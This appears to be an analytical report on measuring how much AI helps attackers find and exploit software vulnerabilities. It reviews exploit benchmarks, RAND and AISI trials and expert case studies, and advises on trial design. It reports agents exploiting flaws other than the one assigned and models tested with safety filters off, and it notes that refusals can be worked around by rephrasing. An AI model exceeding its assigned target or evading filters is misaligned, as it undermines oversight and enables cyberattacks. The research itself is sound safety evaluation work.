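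For discovery, Epoch AI had to rely on less direct evidence. It counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it, or 3.6 times as high, in May. The increase coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave organisations access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free usage, so organisations were searching much harder than before. They would have found just as many vulnerabilities by searching 3.6 times as much with older models, if each search had been as productive as before.

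Separating ability from spending requires testing old and new models on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI found no public source-code benchmark that allowed this comparison, because the strongest models already scored close to the maximum on all of them. The nearest substitute was an unpublished Anthropic test in which models look for flaws in open-source programs and try to exploit them. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. This gap is similar to the one between their crash rates on the Firefox patches, and much smaller than the gap in Firefox exploits. The result is consistent with Epoch AI's view that the main advance was in exploitation, although both tests come from Anthropic.

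The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided a more direct comparison. They had already checked their code with several AI tools when they received results from Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer said he saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding issues than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that older models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so the result may equally mean that it had few flaws left for even a much better model to find.

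AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, tried to show that small models could match Mythos Preview. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to cheap models. All eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model worked out the full problem, while another classed the code as robust.

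Someone who already knew the answer chose which piece of code to show these models, so they did not have to search for it. A real search might involve choosing among hundreds of thousands of files. Fort acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that small models can find and exploit such flaws on their own.

A reader also pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability after the code had been fixed. AISLE then showed the patched FreeBSD code to six of the models three times each. Only one correctly called it safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. The original result was therefore weaker than it looked, because a model that always answers "vulnerable" will spot every real flaw. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's real advantage in discovery may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges better which flaws are serious. Its skill at building exploits helps,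 because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

There is better evidence that AI could already find novel vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed published results on real software in *SoK*, a preprint with co-authors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They concluded that agents were finding, confirming and patching vulnerabilities without human help by October 2025, about six months before Anthropic announced the model. They counted a capability only if most of the flaws an agent reported were genuine, a test that doesn't measure how many flaws the agents missed.

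### Results from late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of published flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it assembled 20 serious flaws in the same engine that had become public between June and August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 39.0% on this newer set, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, compared with 78.5% on ExploitBench.

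Contamination may explain part of the fall, but the newer flaws may also be harder. ExploitBench contains only flaws that are known or strongly suspected to let an attacker run code, while OpenAI describes the newer ones only as high-severity, so some may not allow a full exploit. Either way, the 100% score greatly overstates how well Astra would do on an n-day in the weeks after the flaw is disclosed.

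During the same test, Astra found two unreported vulnerabilities and used them as part of an exploit. Like AutoGPT in the payroll program, it did not use only the intended flaw. This will probably happen more often as models improve, so tests of known vulnerabilities will increasingly measure discovery too unless the scoring checks which flaw the model used.

The security company Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol goals to achieve against current software and devices, without planting any flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. While working on them, Astra discovered several novel vulnerabilities, including one in a widely used database system. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. The challenges are more realistic than a benchmark of old flaws, but some can be solved with a known vulnerability,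 so the totals don't measure discovery alone.

OpenAI has since released a specialised model, which the company's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes as a major leap in security research. Press accounts differ on what the model did. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a CyberScoop report that it developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, and a TechCrunch report that it prepared patches for 948 potential issues at a cost of $1.2 million. The result would be extraordinary in both discovery and exploitation if CyberScoop is right, but if TechCrunch is right, some of the 948 may not be vulnerabilities. In either case, the cost is about $1,270 per item.

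Discovery is far from solved when models lack the source code. On a private set of 100 web tasks, where models received neither code nor hints, the best model had solved 22 by late November, according to BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*

### Why these results do not measure uplift

None of these tests had a control group of people working without AI. Fang and colleagues estimated that their agent was 2.8 times cheaper than a human expert, assuming the expert would need 30 minutes per vulnerability at $50 an hour. Zhu and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, later spent between 5 and 24 hours setting up and exploiting each flaw in CVE-Bench. Their time included preparing the software, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show how much the cost comparison depends on the time assumed for the human expert.

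The missing control group matters even more when comparing known and novel vulnerabilities. Liang and colleagues' system succeeded on 88% of flaws with a description and 59% without one, but this doesn't show that AI helps attackers more when they have a description. Suppose people without AI would succeed 70% of the time with the description and 10% without it, and people with AI would do as well as the system did alone. Uplift would then be 18 percentage points with the description and 49 without it, even though the system succeeds more often with the description.

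People using AI would probably not match the score the system gets alone. They could do worse, because they might ask for the wrong thing, distrust a correct answer or fail to set up the agent. The researchers in these tests had already installed the vulnerable software, supplied the right patch and written programs to check the result, all of which a participant in a trial might have to do.

People working with an agent could also do better than the agent alone. Codex often stopped with much of its budget left, and a participant could tell it to continue. A participant might also notice that an agent was repeating one type of attack, as GPT-4 did, and suggest another. This help may be more useful in a search for novel vulnerabilities than in work from a patch, because there are more wrong directions to take, but this is a guess that still needs to be tested in a trial.

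For skilled participants, uplift also depends on whether they and the AI succeed on the same flaws, which the AI's solo score doesn't show. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of the 18 Firefox flaws. A hypothetical group of experts might also be able to exploit 8 without AI. If these were the same 8, access to the model would not raise the experts' success rate, though it might save them time. If they were 8 different flaws, the experts could exploit 16 with the model's help, an uplift of 44 percentage points.

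Public records don't yet show attackers exploiting flaws much faster. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably. This is weak evidence about uplift, because developers restricted their strongest models and some attacks are never recorded. Still, it suggests that a model's ability to write an exploit within hours has not directly led to faster attacks.

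In the most recent government test, reported in December 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the designers had not planted a route for an attacker and that the models' cyber safeguards were off. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), although a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI expects that a person guiding the agent could improve on these results, but it did not test how much the models would help a human attacker.

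## What trials with human participants have found

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI and compared their results on known and novel vulnerabilities of similar difficulty. The closest is a trial that AISI commissioned, but its participants used 2025 chatbots, and AI agents have since solved all its challenges. The evidence on skilled users comes from a study of reverse engineering and from experts' accounts of their own work. It suggests AI has become much more useful to them, but it doesn't measure by how much.

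### The RAND trial

AISI asked RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of the 157 participants could use leading AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest worked without AI. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks that together make up a complete attack.

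On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. AI may still have helped people get further along those chains, which completion rates wouldn't measure.

Most of the estimates for completing a whole chain were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the trial had 40 people in each of four groups (novices and technical participants, with and without AI), and completion rose with AI from 30% to 48% among novices and from 60% to 65% among technical participants. The 95% confidence interval for the novices' uplift would run from about −3 to 39 percentage points. The 13-point gap between the two uplifts would have an even wider interval, from about −17 to 43 points. The trial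 is therefore only weak evidence that novices gained more than technical participants.

Among novices, AI helped most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, instead of improving their performance on every task. This fits Mattei and colleagues' finding that most of their beginners made no progress until they received a hint. Another possible explanation is that fewer people reached the later questions, which would have given the trial less chance of detecting help with them. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studies a novice using a more autonomous hacking tool, but a single participant is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

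If the onboarding explanation is right, the chatbots of 2025 probably gave novices more uplift with known vulnerabilities than with novel ones. A chatbot can help with the early steps of both tasks, but most of the work of finding a novel flaw comes after those steps.

The trial can't confirm this, because RAND's summary does not specify which tasks used published flaws. It lists only the areas the challenges covered, which were network operations, operating system exploitation, and vulnerability discovery and exploitation. The word "discovery" suggests that participants had to find at least one flaw themselves, but it could still have been in the CVE catalogue, as the flaws in CVE-Bench's "zero-day" setting are. The 18-point uplift therefore can't count as a result for either known or novel vulnerabilities.

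Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Refusals may have reduced uplift. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-up messages. An attacker using a model with weaker safeguards would have lost less time.

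### The 2026 retest

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The participants in the original trial had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

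The retest shows that the original results are a poor guide to what people can do with AI now. In 2025, almost none of the participants with a chatbot completed the harder chains. By April 2026, an agent that anyone could buy completed them with hardly any help, and more capable models have appeared since.

Like other tests of AI working alone, the retest doesn't measure uplift, because it had no new participants and no control group. The researchers operating the agent knew that the challenges had solutions. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical users may still find the installation daunting, although a chatbot can help them. If 60% of novices got the agent to work and almost none succeeded without it, uplift would be about 60 percentage points, more than three times the largest completion uplift that RAND reported from the original trial.

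The times and costs may also be slightly too low, because Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that another model had left on the target. Organisers of an uplift trial should give every participant a fresh copy of the target. Otherwise, one person's success could make the task easier for the next.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled novices will probably be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. They used to depend on attack code written by more skilled people, but an agent can now write it on demand. This claim about known vulnerabilities is plausible given how well Mythos Preview did with Firefox patches. But the retest supports it only indirectly. The targets had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and if the agent had to find some of the flaws itself, its success is as much evidence of skill at finding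 flaws as of skill at exploiting published ones.

With agents this strong, nearly everyone who has one may succeed on both tasks. Any difference in uplift between the tasks would then come from how hard each is for people without AI.

### How AI's advantage varies with difficulty

The best data on how difficulty affects AI's advantage come from NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking competition in November 2025 with 36 challenges. The organiser, Hack The Box, sells cybersecurity training. Its briefing, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that worked without AI. On average, the AI teams' solve rate was 2.40 times that of the other teams on very easy challenges, 3.89 times on medium ones and 2.97 times on hard ones.

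From the very easy challenges to the easy ones, AI teams' advantage over other teams grew as a ratio but shrank in percentage points. AI teams solved 42.6% of the very easy challenges and other teams solved 19.1%, a ratio of 2.2 and a difference of 23.5 points. On the easy challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, a ratio of 3.4 and a difference of 14.2 points. Ratios are less reliable on difficult challenges, because when hardly any teams succeed, a few extra solves can change the ratio a great deal.

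Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the results as possibly the largest controlled dataset of this kind. But the teams chose whether to enter with AI, so those that did may already have been more skilled or committed. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the result, since its briefing urges employers to train staff to work with AI.

NeuroGrid didn't compare published flaws with unpublished ones, but it found that AI's apparent advantage varied a lot with difficulty. A trial that used easy known vulnerabilities and hard novel ones might therefore find a difference in uplift caused by difficulty rather than by whether the flaws were public.

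Competitions may also become less useful for finding out what people can do without AI, because strong teams that don't use it seem to be getting harder to find. In a 2026 contest described in Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 17 of the top 25 teams had accounts for AI agents, though the company acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents caused the teams' success.

### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

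Most evidence from 2025 is about people with limited skill, but experts do much of the work of finding novel vulnerabilities. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 novices and 24 experts as they reverse engineered two programs. The researchers wrote both programs and gave them flaws that would let an outsider read a secret file. Each participant analysed one program, chosen at random, with AI and the other without it. They could read the reconstructed code but not run it. The AI, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o or a model of similar age, could summarise code, suggest names for its parts, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions.

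Participants explained in writing how to get the secret file. The researchers scored their understanding out of 8 and divided the score by the minutes each person had taken. With AI, the novices' average rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a 98% increase before rounding. The experts' average hardly changed.

The measure is points per minute, which can be higher for people who stop early. Somebody who earns 2 points in 20 minutes gets 0.10, while somebody who earns 6 points in 100 minutes gets only 0.06, despite understanding far more. A doubled rate therefore does not mean that twice as many novices found the flaws. A partial explanation produced quickly may also be worthless to an attacker.

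Basque and colleagues also say that novices with AI matched the experts, because they found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. But several of the same researchers point out in a later paper, *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), that a test for differences can't show that two groups are the same. For the same reason, the earlier study doesn't prove that AI gave experts no help. With only 24 experts, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

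Experts using AI spent much less time on four parts of the programs that contained common, publicly documented algorithms, but took at least three times as long on two parts with custom code. The models were evidently better with material that resembled their training data. This gives some support to the hypothesis that AI helps most with published flaws. The support is limited because a standard algorithm can contain a novel vulnerability, and a published vulnerability can be in code that isn't in any model's training data.

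AI was also poor at finding the flaws themselves. Three participants reported a nonexistent memory error because the AI had suggested it, and they spent well over twice the average time on that code. Scores were lower among people who used the vulnerability-finding feature more, but participants used it only 34 times, and the correlation may arise because those who were already stuck were more likely to try it. Still, one expert described ChatGPT as "really good for code understanding, not good for finding complex vulnerabilities".

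That judgement is now out of date. Doria and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine newer models working alone. Three of them, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, scored statistically no more than one point out of seven below the best human participants on understanding the programs. Training data may have helped the models, because the earlier paper explains how to solve both programs. Even so, an expert could now probably give a program of this size to an agent and get a very good analysis quickly. Doria and colleagues did not test whether an expert and an agent together would do better than either alone.

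The original study's design would suit a comparison of known and novel vulnerabilities, because each person works both with and without AI. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses a similar design to study how people repair vulnerabilities. Participants fix two programs by hand and two with AI, with 30 minutes for each. The researchers don't reveal the type or location of the flaw, so participants have to diagnose it first. Diagnosis resembles discovery, but repairing a flaw and exploiting it take different skills, so the study can't measure uplift in attacks.

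### An expert searching for new flaws with AI

The most detailed account of an expert using AI to find novel vulnerabilities is *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026). James Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, which makes software for testing website security. He had already spent four years researching desync flaws when he built a system to look for them. These flaws occur when two web servers differ in where they split one request from the next, which can let an attacker interfere with other visitors' requests.

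He first tested whether AI could reinvent a technique for studying servers that he had developed but never published. When he asked a general question, the best models at the time never found it. When he asked about a narrower problem and ruled out one obvious answer, they succeeded 5% of the time. He then added a related idea from his earlier work, and the success rate fell to zero because the models concentrated on the wrong part of it. Shortly before publication, he repeated this last version with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rate rose to 30%.

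This is a clever way to avoid contamination, but less useful for estimating what an expert could achieve with AI on a real problem. Because Kettle knew the answer, he could tell which narrower question to ask and which idea might help, while someone still looking for the technique would have had to guess. The test was also about a research technique, not a vulnerability in a particular program.

According to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), the full system read 138 technical specifications and used them to generate 30,000 possible attacks. It tested these on websites whose owners permitted such research, and confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems. The number of novel vulnerabilities was smaller, because one discovery alone affected more than 200 websites.

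Kettle found that even the strongest models had a "terrible" understanding of how to exploit desync flaws and made mistakes he would expect from poorly trained beginners. They repeatedly mistook normal server behaviour for a successful attack. He eliminated these false positives by using ordinary code, which the AI could not change, to decide whether an attack had worked. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the biggest recent improvement was in exploitation. Those tests involved memory errors and similar flaws in software that the model could run and study privately, whereas Kettle's system dealt with live websites and a specialised type of attack. AI's strengths may therefore depend on the type of vulnerability as much as on whether it is known.

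Kettle helped most by following up strange results. The AI made small connections between findings but struggled with larger ones, even when he prompted it heavily. The most important discovery was that some servers process incoming requests with code meant for responses, which exposes them to a new range of attacks. The AI proposed this, and Kettle recognised its importance and confirmed it. He believes that "neither of us would have discovered it alone".

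He may be right, but there is no version of the project without AI to compare it with. Kettle had presented new research at Black Hat, a major security conference, for ten consecutive years, so he would probably have found something anyway. His account is good evidence that an expert and AI can find novel vulnerabilities together, but we can't tell from it how much of the result was uplift.

Similarly, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that security companies with early access to Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 models consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings. Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with the models, compared with the 5 to 10 it usually finds in a month. About 30% of the models' reports were false positives, and the company may have searched much harder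 than usual, so the increase can't be treated as uplift.

Lee Klarich, the company's chief product officer, told Axios that attackers would learn to use these models faster than defenders, because attackers already understand how to exploit software. If so, skilled attackers may now gain more from AI than novices, at least when looking for novel vulnerabilities. That would reverse the pattern in the RAND and reverse-engineering studies, where novices appeared to gain more. Testing this would require a trial that gives current agents to both novices and experts.

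## Setting difficulty tiers

A difficulty tier is a group of tasks that people of a stated skill solve at a similar rate. You can't tell much about a task's tier from whether its flaw is public. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who takes control of the current version of V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, even if the flaw is already public. The size of the reward suggests that the task is hard. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) built a test from 41 flaws that qualified for this reward.

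A novel flaw can also be easier to use than a known one. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 898 known flaws to exploit. GPT-5.5 took control of the target in 210 cases, but in 90 of them it used a different flaw from the one it was given. Agents usually noticed a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Occasionally an agent decided that its assigned flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. The software was old, so some of these alternatives may already have been public rather than newly discovered.

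The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is a particularly hard target. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of ExploitGym's 193 kernel flaws, or 11%, even when given a description and a triggering input. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12 of the 100 private web tasks that BB Arena sets without source code or hints. The comparison is loose because Sol is the newer model and the rules differ, but it gives no reason to assume that the known kernel flaws were easier.

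Organisers have to control difficulty to separate its effect from that of novelty. Difficulty depends on the information participants receive, the exploit they have to build and the target they attack.

### Information

Organisers can help participants most by supplying a working exploit. In progressively harder tiers, they might supply a description of the flaw with its patch, the description alone, only an approximate location such as the name of the affected component, or nothing. How much each item helps depends on the participant. An expert may learn more from a patch than from a description, while a beginner who can't follow the code may learn almost nothing from the patch.

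ExploitGym lets users include or withhold the description, the patch and the triggering input separately, and withholds the patch by default. ExploitBench supplies the patch and a short description but no triggering input. According to Epoch AI, CyberGym, an older suite of 1,507 published flaws, supplies a description and requires an input that crashes the program. The answer to a CyberGym task is therefore part of ExploitGym's starting material. Many of ExploitGym's flaws come from CyberGym, so the same flaw could be an easy task in one suite and a hard one in the other.

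A triggering input may also help less than organisers expect. For one V8 flaw, the input in ExploitGym crashed only a debug build of the engine. On the released version it caused a harmless error, so GPT-5.4 had to work out the underlying bug before it could start on an exploit. Organisers should test each hint on the exact software that participants will attack.

### The exploit and the protections

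Some flaws, such as many in an operating system's kernel, are hard to exploit even with full information. Wang and colleagues explain that everything running on the machine shares the kernel's memory, so an attacker struggles to predict its layout. Many kernel flaws also depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a failed attempt may crash the whole system and leave few clues about what went wrong.

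Difficulty also depends on the type of flaw. In Lee and Brumley's tests, publicly available models made the most progress on errors in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser. They made little progress on errors in the part of V8 that rewrites JavaScript to make it faster, which take more steps to reason through. Mythos Preview, the strongest model, succeeded on both types, so the classification that fitted the weaker models did not apply to it.

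Finding a flaw can also be easier or harder for a model than exploiting it. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable system, at spotting vulnerabilities but well behind it at building exploits. A task that requires both steps should have a separate difficulty rating for each.

Organisers can adjust the difficulty of an exploit by switching protections on or off. These include randomised memory layout and V8's sandbox, which confines an attacker to a limited area of memory. Wang and colleagues first ran ExploitGym with such protections off, then turned them on and repeated the tasks each model had solved. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The protections may not account for the whole drop, because models often fail on a second attempt at a task they have solved. Repeating the tasks with the protections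 still off would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

The score depends on more than protections. Mythos Preview exploited 38 of the 185 V8 flaws in ExploitGym (21%) with protections off, and 18 of 41 in ExploitBench (44%) with them on. But ExploitBench supplied the patch, counted the best of three attempts and used only flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected an attacker could use to run code. Organisers therefore can't take a flaw's tier from another benchmark without copying the rest of its set-up.

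### The target

The size of the target matters most when participants have to find the flaw themselves, because a larger program gives them more code to search. Withholding the source code makes the search harder still, but it may not do so equally for both groups. OpenAI reports that on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test without source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. Withholding the source code could therefore stop most of the control group while barely slowing participants who have Astra, which would raise the measured uplift.

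Surrounding systems add difficulty even when the flaw stays the same. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests known flaws both on a single computer and in networks of several computers, some of them fully patched. Several models exploited one flaw when it was on its own, but none did so in the mixed network. Other PACEbench tasks require an attacker to break into one computer to reach the next.

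In PACEbench's defended tasks, a firewall with no publicly known weakness protects a web application with a known flaw. The participant has to find a new way past the firewall before exploiting the flaw. A trial that labelled this a known-vulnerability task would also be testing discovery, so organisers should classify a task by everything it requires.

### How existing suites rank their tasks

AISI divides its hacking challenges into four tiers named after the skill they require: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks. The names are easy to understand, but people designing a trial need to know how many apprentices would solve an apprentice task in an afternoon,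 and the names alone don't establish that.

Liu and colleagues based difficulty on human results instead. They took 17 known flaws from training platforms where many practitioners had already attempted them, and recorded the share who had solved each one, which ranged from 30% to 86%. Fewer models solved the flaws with lower human pass rates. The exceptions included two flaws that people found difficult but agents could solve, perhaps because an agent can quickly try many variations of an attack.

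Of these methods, human pass rates are the best starting point for an uplift trial, because the control group consists of people. But PACEbench's rates come from people who chose to attempt each challenge on those platforms. Experts may have been more likely to try the hard challenges, which would make those challenges look easier than they are. A trial of novices would need pass rates from novices.

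Irregular sorted the 226 challenges it gave GPT-6 Astra into tiers by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. If the tiers were similar in size, the nine-point gap between medium and hard could easily be chance. Even so, the predictions failed to separate those two tiers, at least for this model. Expert judgement is useful for choosing candidate tasks, but organisers can't rely on the tiers until somebody has attempted the tasks.

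### Floor and ceiling effects

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds, so the results don't show real differences between the groups. If one of 50 people succeeds without AI and two of 50 succeed with it, the measured uplift is two percentage points, which the trial can't distinguish from no effect. AI may still have brought many participants much closer to success. RAND's harder attack chains had a floor effect in 2025, but by 2026 an agent could solve them almost unaided.

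A ceiling effect is the opposite problem, in which almost everybody succeeds. If it affects both groups, as it might with a famous flaw that has a public exploit, AI can barely raise the success rate. If it affects only the AI group, the trial still shows that AI helps, but the comparison between known and novel vulnerabilities becomes unreliable. Suppose 98% of people with AI succeed on both tasks, while 70% of people without it succeed on the known flaw and 10% on the novel one. Uplift is then 28 points for the known flaw and 88 for the novel one. That 60-point difference comes entirely from the control group's success rates, so it doesn't show whether the AI is better at one task than the other.

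Partial credit can reduce floor effects. Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers. An agent first runs the faulty code, then triggers the flaw, gains limited control of memory inside the sandbox, extends that control beyond the sandbox, and finally takes over the program. Automatic tests check each stage. In the main version of the test, none of the eight publicly available models achieved the final capability, running code of the attacker's choice, but they differed widely on the earlier stages. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained limited control of memory for 16 of the 41 flaws and Claude Opus 4.7 for 12, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for none.

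Scores on early stages can also hit a ceiling. Every model ran the faulty code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws, because the patch showed where that code was. The stages also differ in difficulty and in usefulness to an attacker, so earning eight of the 16 capabilities doesn't mean someone is halfway to an exploit. A trial should report how many people in each group reached each stage instead of averaging the scores.

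Unsolvable tasks also lower scores and reduce measured uplift. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that an attacker could probably use only 60% to 70% of its flaws to run code, even with protections off. If 35% of a trial's tasks were impossible and AI gave 40 points of uplift on the rest, average uplift would be only 26 points. This would distort the comparison between known and novel flaws if organisers had proved every known flaw exploitable but had not checked the novel ones. An expert should therefore build a working exploit for each planted or published flaw before the trial.

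### Matching known and novel tasks

Organisers can separate novelty from difficulty by including both known and novel vulnerabilities in every tier. The example below assumes that participants have some hacking experience and eight hours per task. The novel tasks contain unpublished flaws that the organisers planted. The success rates are invented.

| Tier | Known vulnerability | Without AI → with AI | Novel vulnerability | Without AI → with AI |
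|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Flaw in a small web application, with the advisory and patch | 70% → 90% | Common type of flaw in a small web application, with the source code | 70% → 88% |
| Middle | Memory error in a media player, with the patch | 40% → 75% | Memory error in a similar program, with the source code and the name of the component | 40% → 70% |
| Hard | Kernel flaw, with only a description and with protections on | 10% → 50% | Flaw in a large program, with no source code and no hints | 10% → 40% |

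In the full table, uplift is greater for the known flaw in every tier: 20 points against 18, 35 against 30, and 40 against 30. But a trial that used only the easy known task and the hard novel one would find 20 points of uplift for the known flaw and 30 for the novel one, so AI would wrongly appear to help more with discovery. This would happen because uplift in this example rises with difficulty, and the novel task was harder.

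The tiers should be based on the success rate of the control group, which works without AI. If organisers matched tasks by how often the AI group succeeded, they would remove part of the effect they want to measure. If they used the average of both groups, a new model would change every tier, even if the control group did exactly as well as before.

Organisers will seldom match the difficulty of known and novel tasks at the first attempt. Suppose 40% of people solve the middle-tier known task without AI, but only 20% solve the novel one. Organisers could make the novel task easier by using a smaller program or allowing more time. Either would usually be better than revealing the function that contains the flaw, which would remove most of the search that the task is supposed to test. They could also make an easy known task harder by switching on protections, but success would then depend more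 on building exploits.

Two tasks with the same success rate can be difficult for different reasons. People may fail at the hard known task because they can't defeat the protections, and at the hard novel one because they never find the flaw. AI could be much better at overcoming one of these obstacles than the other. The trial is partly meant to measure that difference, but it shouldn't measure the quirks of a particular flaw, so each cell of the table should contain several flaws. Organisers can also use the same types of flaw, similar programs and the same protections for known and novel tasks, so that the main remaining difference is having to find the flaw.

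### Piloting the tasks

The first pilot should test people who resemble the trial's participants and have the same time, tools and instructions, but no AI. Small pilots measure difficulty only roughly. If four of ten people solve a task, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so the task could belong in any of the three tiers. If 16 of 40 solve it, the interval narrows to about 25% to 57%. If none of ten solve it, the true rate could still be as high as 31%.

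Piloting six kinds of task with 40 people each would be expensive, especially when every attempt takes a day. Organisers can save money by first asking a few experts to remove tasks that are broken or obviously unsuitable. People who saw a task in the pilot should not attempt it in the trial.

If organisers pilot 20 tasks and keep those with success rates near 40%, some will have reached that figure by luck, and their rates will change when new people attempt them. Organisers should therefore use the control group's success rates to check whether the known and novel tasks are still equally difficult before interpreting the difference in uplift between them.

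The next pilot should use the AI agent that participants will have. Running the agent without a person is a cheap and quick way to find tasks that are too easy with AI. If it solves a task within an hour every time, most participants who can operate it probably will too. If the agent fails, organisers still need a few people to try the task with it, because a person may be able to guide it past the point where it gets stuck.

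This pilot has to use the same safeguards as the trial. Wang and colleagues' main results came from models with their safety filters off. When they tried GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's standard filters and an ordinary prompt, the filters blocked every attempt to build an exploit, and 88.2% of attempts ended before the agent had taken any action. On tasks that looked suitable without the filters, an AI group using the filtered model would score at or near the bottom of the scale, unless participants found a request that the filters allowed.

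Time limits and prompts also have to match. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours. Doubling a two-hour limit would therefore make the suite easier for Mythos Preview but not for Opus 4.6. Lee and Brumley also tested prompts that told models to submit partial work or continue when they stopped early. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained limited control of memory for 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for only 8, down from 16, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

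Dropping tasks based on the AI pilot's results can bias the trial. If organisers remove everything the AI solves easily, they will probably understate its average uplift, and if they remove everything it can't solve, they will overstate it. They should set the difficulty limits before the pilot, apply them equally to known and novel tasks, and publish the results for the tasks they dropped. The trial can then measure uplift on moderately difficult tasks without implying that AI helps equally with all tasks.

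### How quickly tiers age

According to Cheng and colleagues, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May, and by early September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it. RAND's trial lasted slightly longer than the time between those two events, so a tier that separates the groups when a trial begins could be one on which new models get full marks by the time it ends.

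The table gives recent scores for these suites. All are for AI working without human participants.

| Suite | Task | Recent score | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Cause a crash, given a description | 83%, Mythos Preview | Very little |
| ExploitBench | Build an exploit for V8, given the patch and with protections on | 100%, GPT-6 Astra | None |
| ExploitGym | Build an exploit, given a triggering input | 48.5%, GPT-6 Cyber | Some, but less than the score suggests |
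| AISI's expert tier | Solve an expert hacking challenge | 73%, Mythos Preview | Probably little for newer models |
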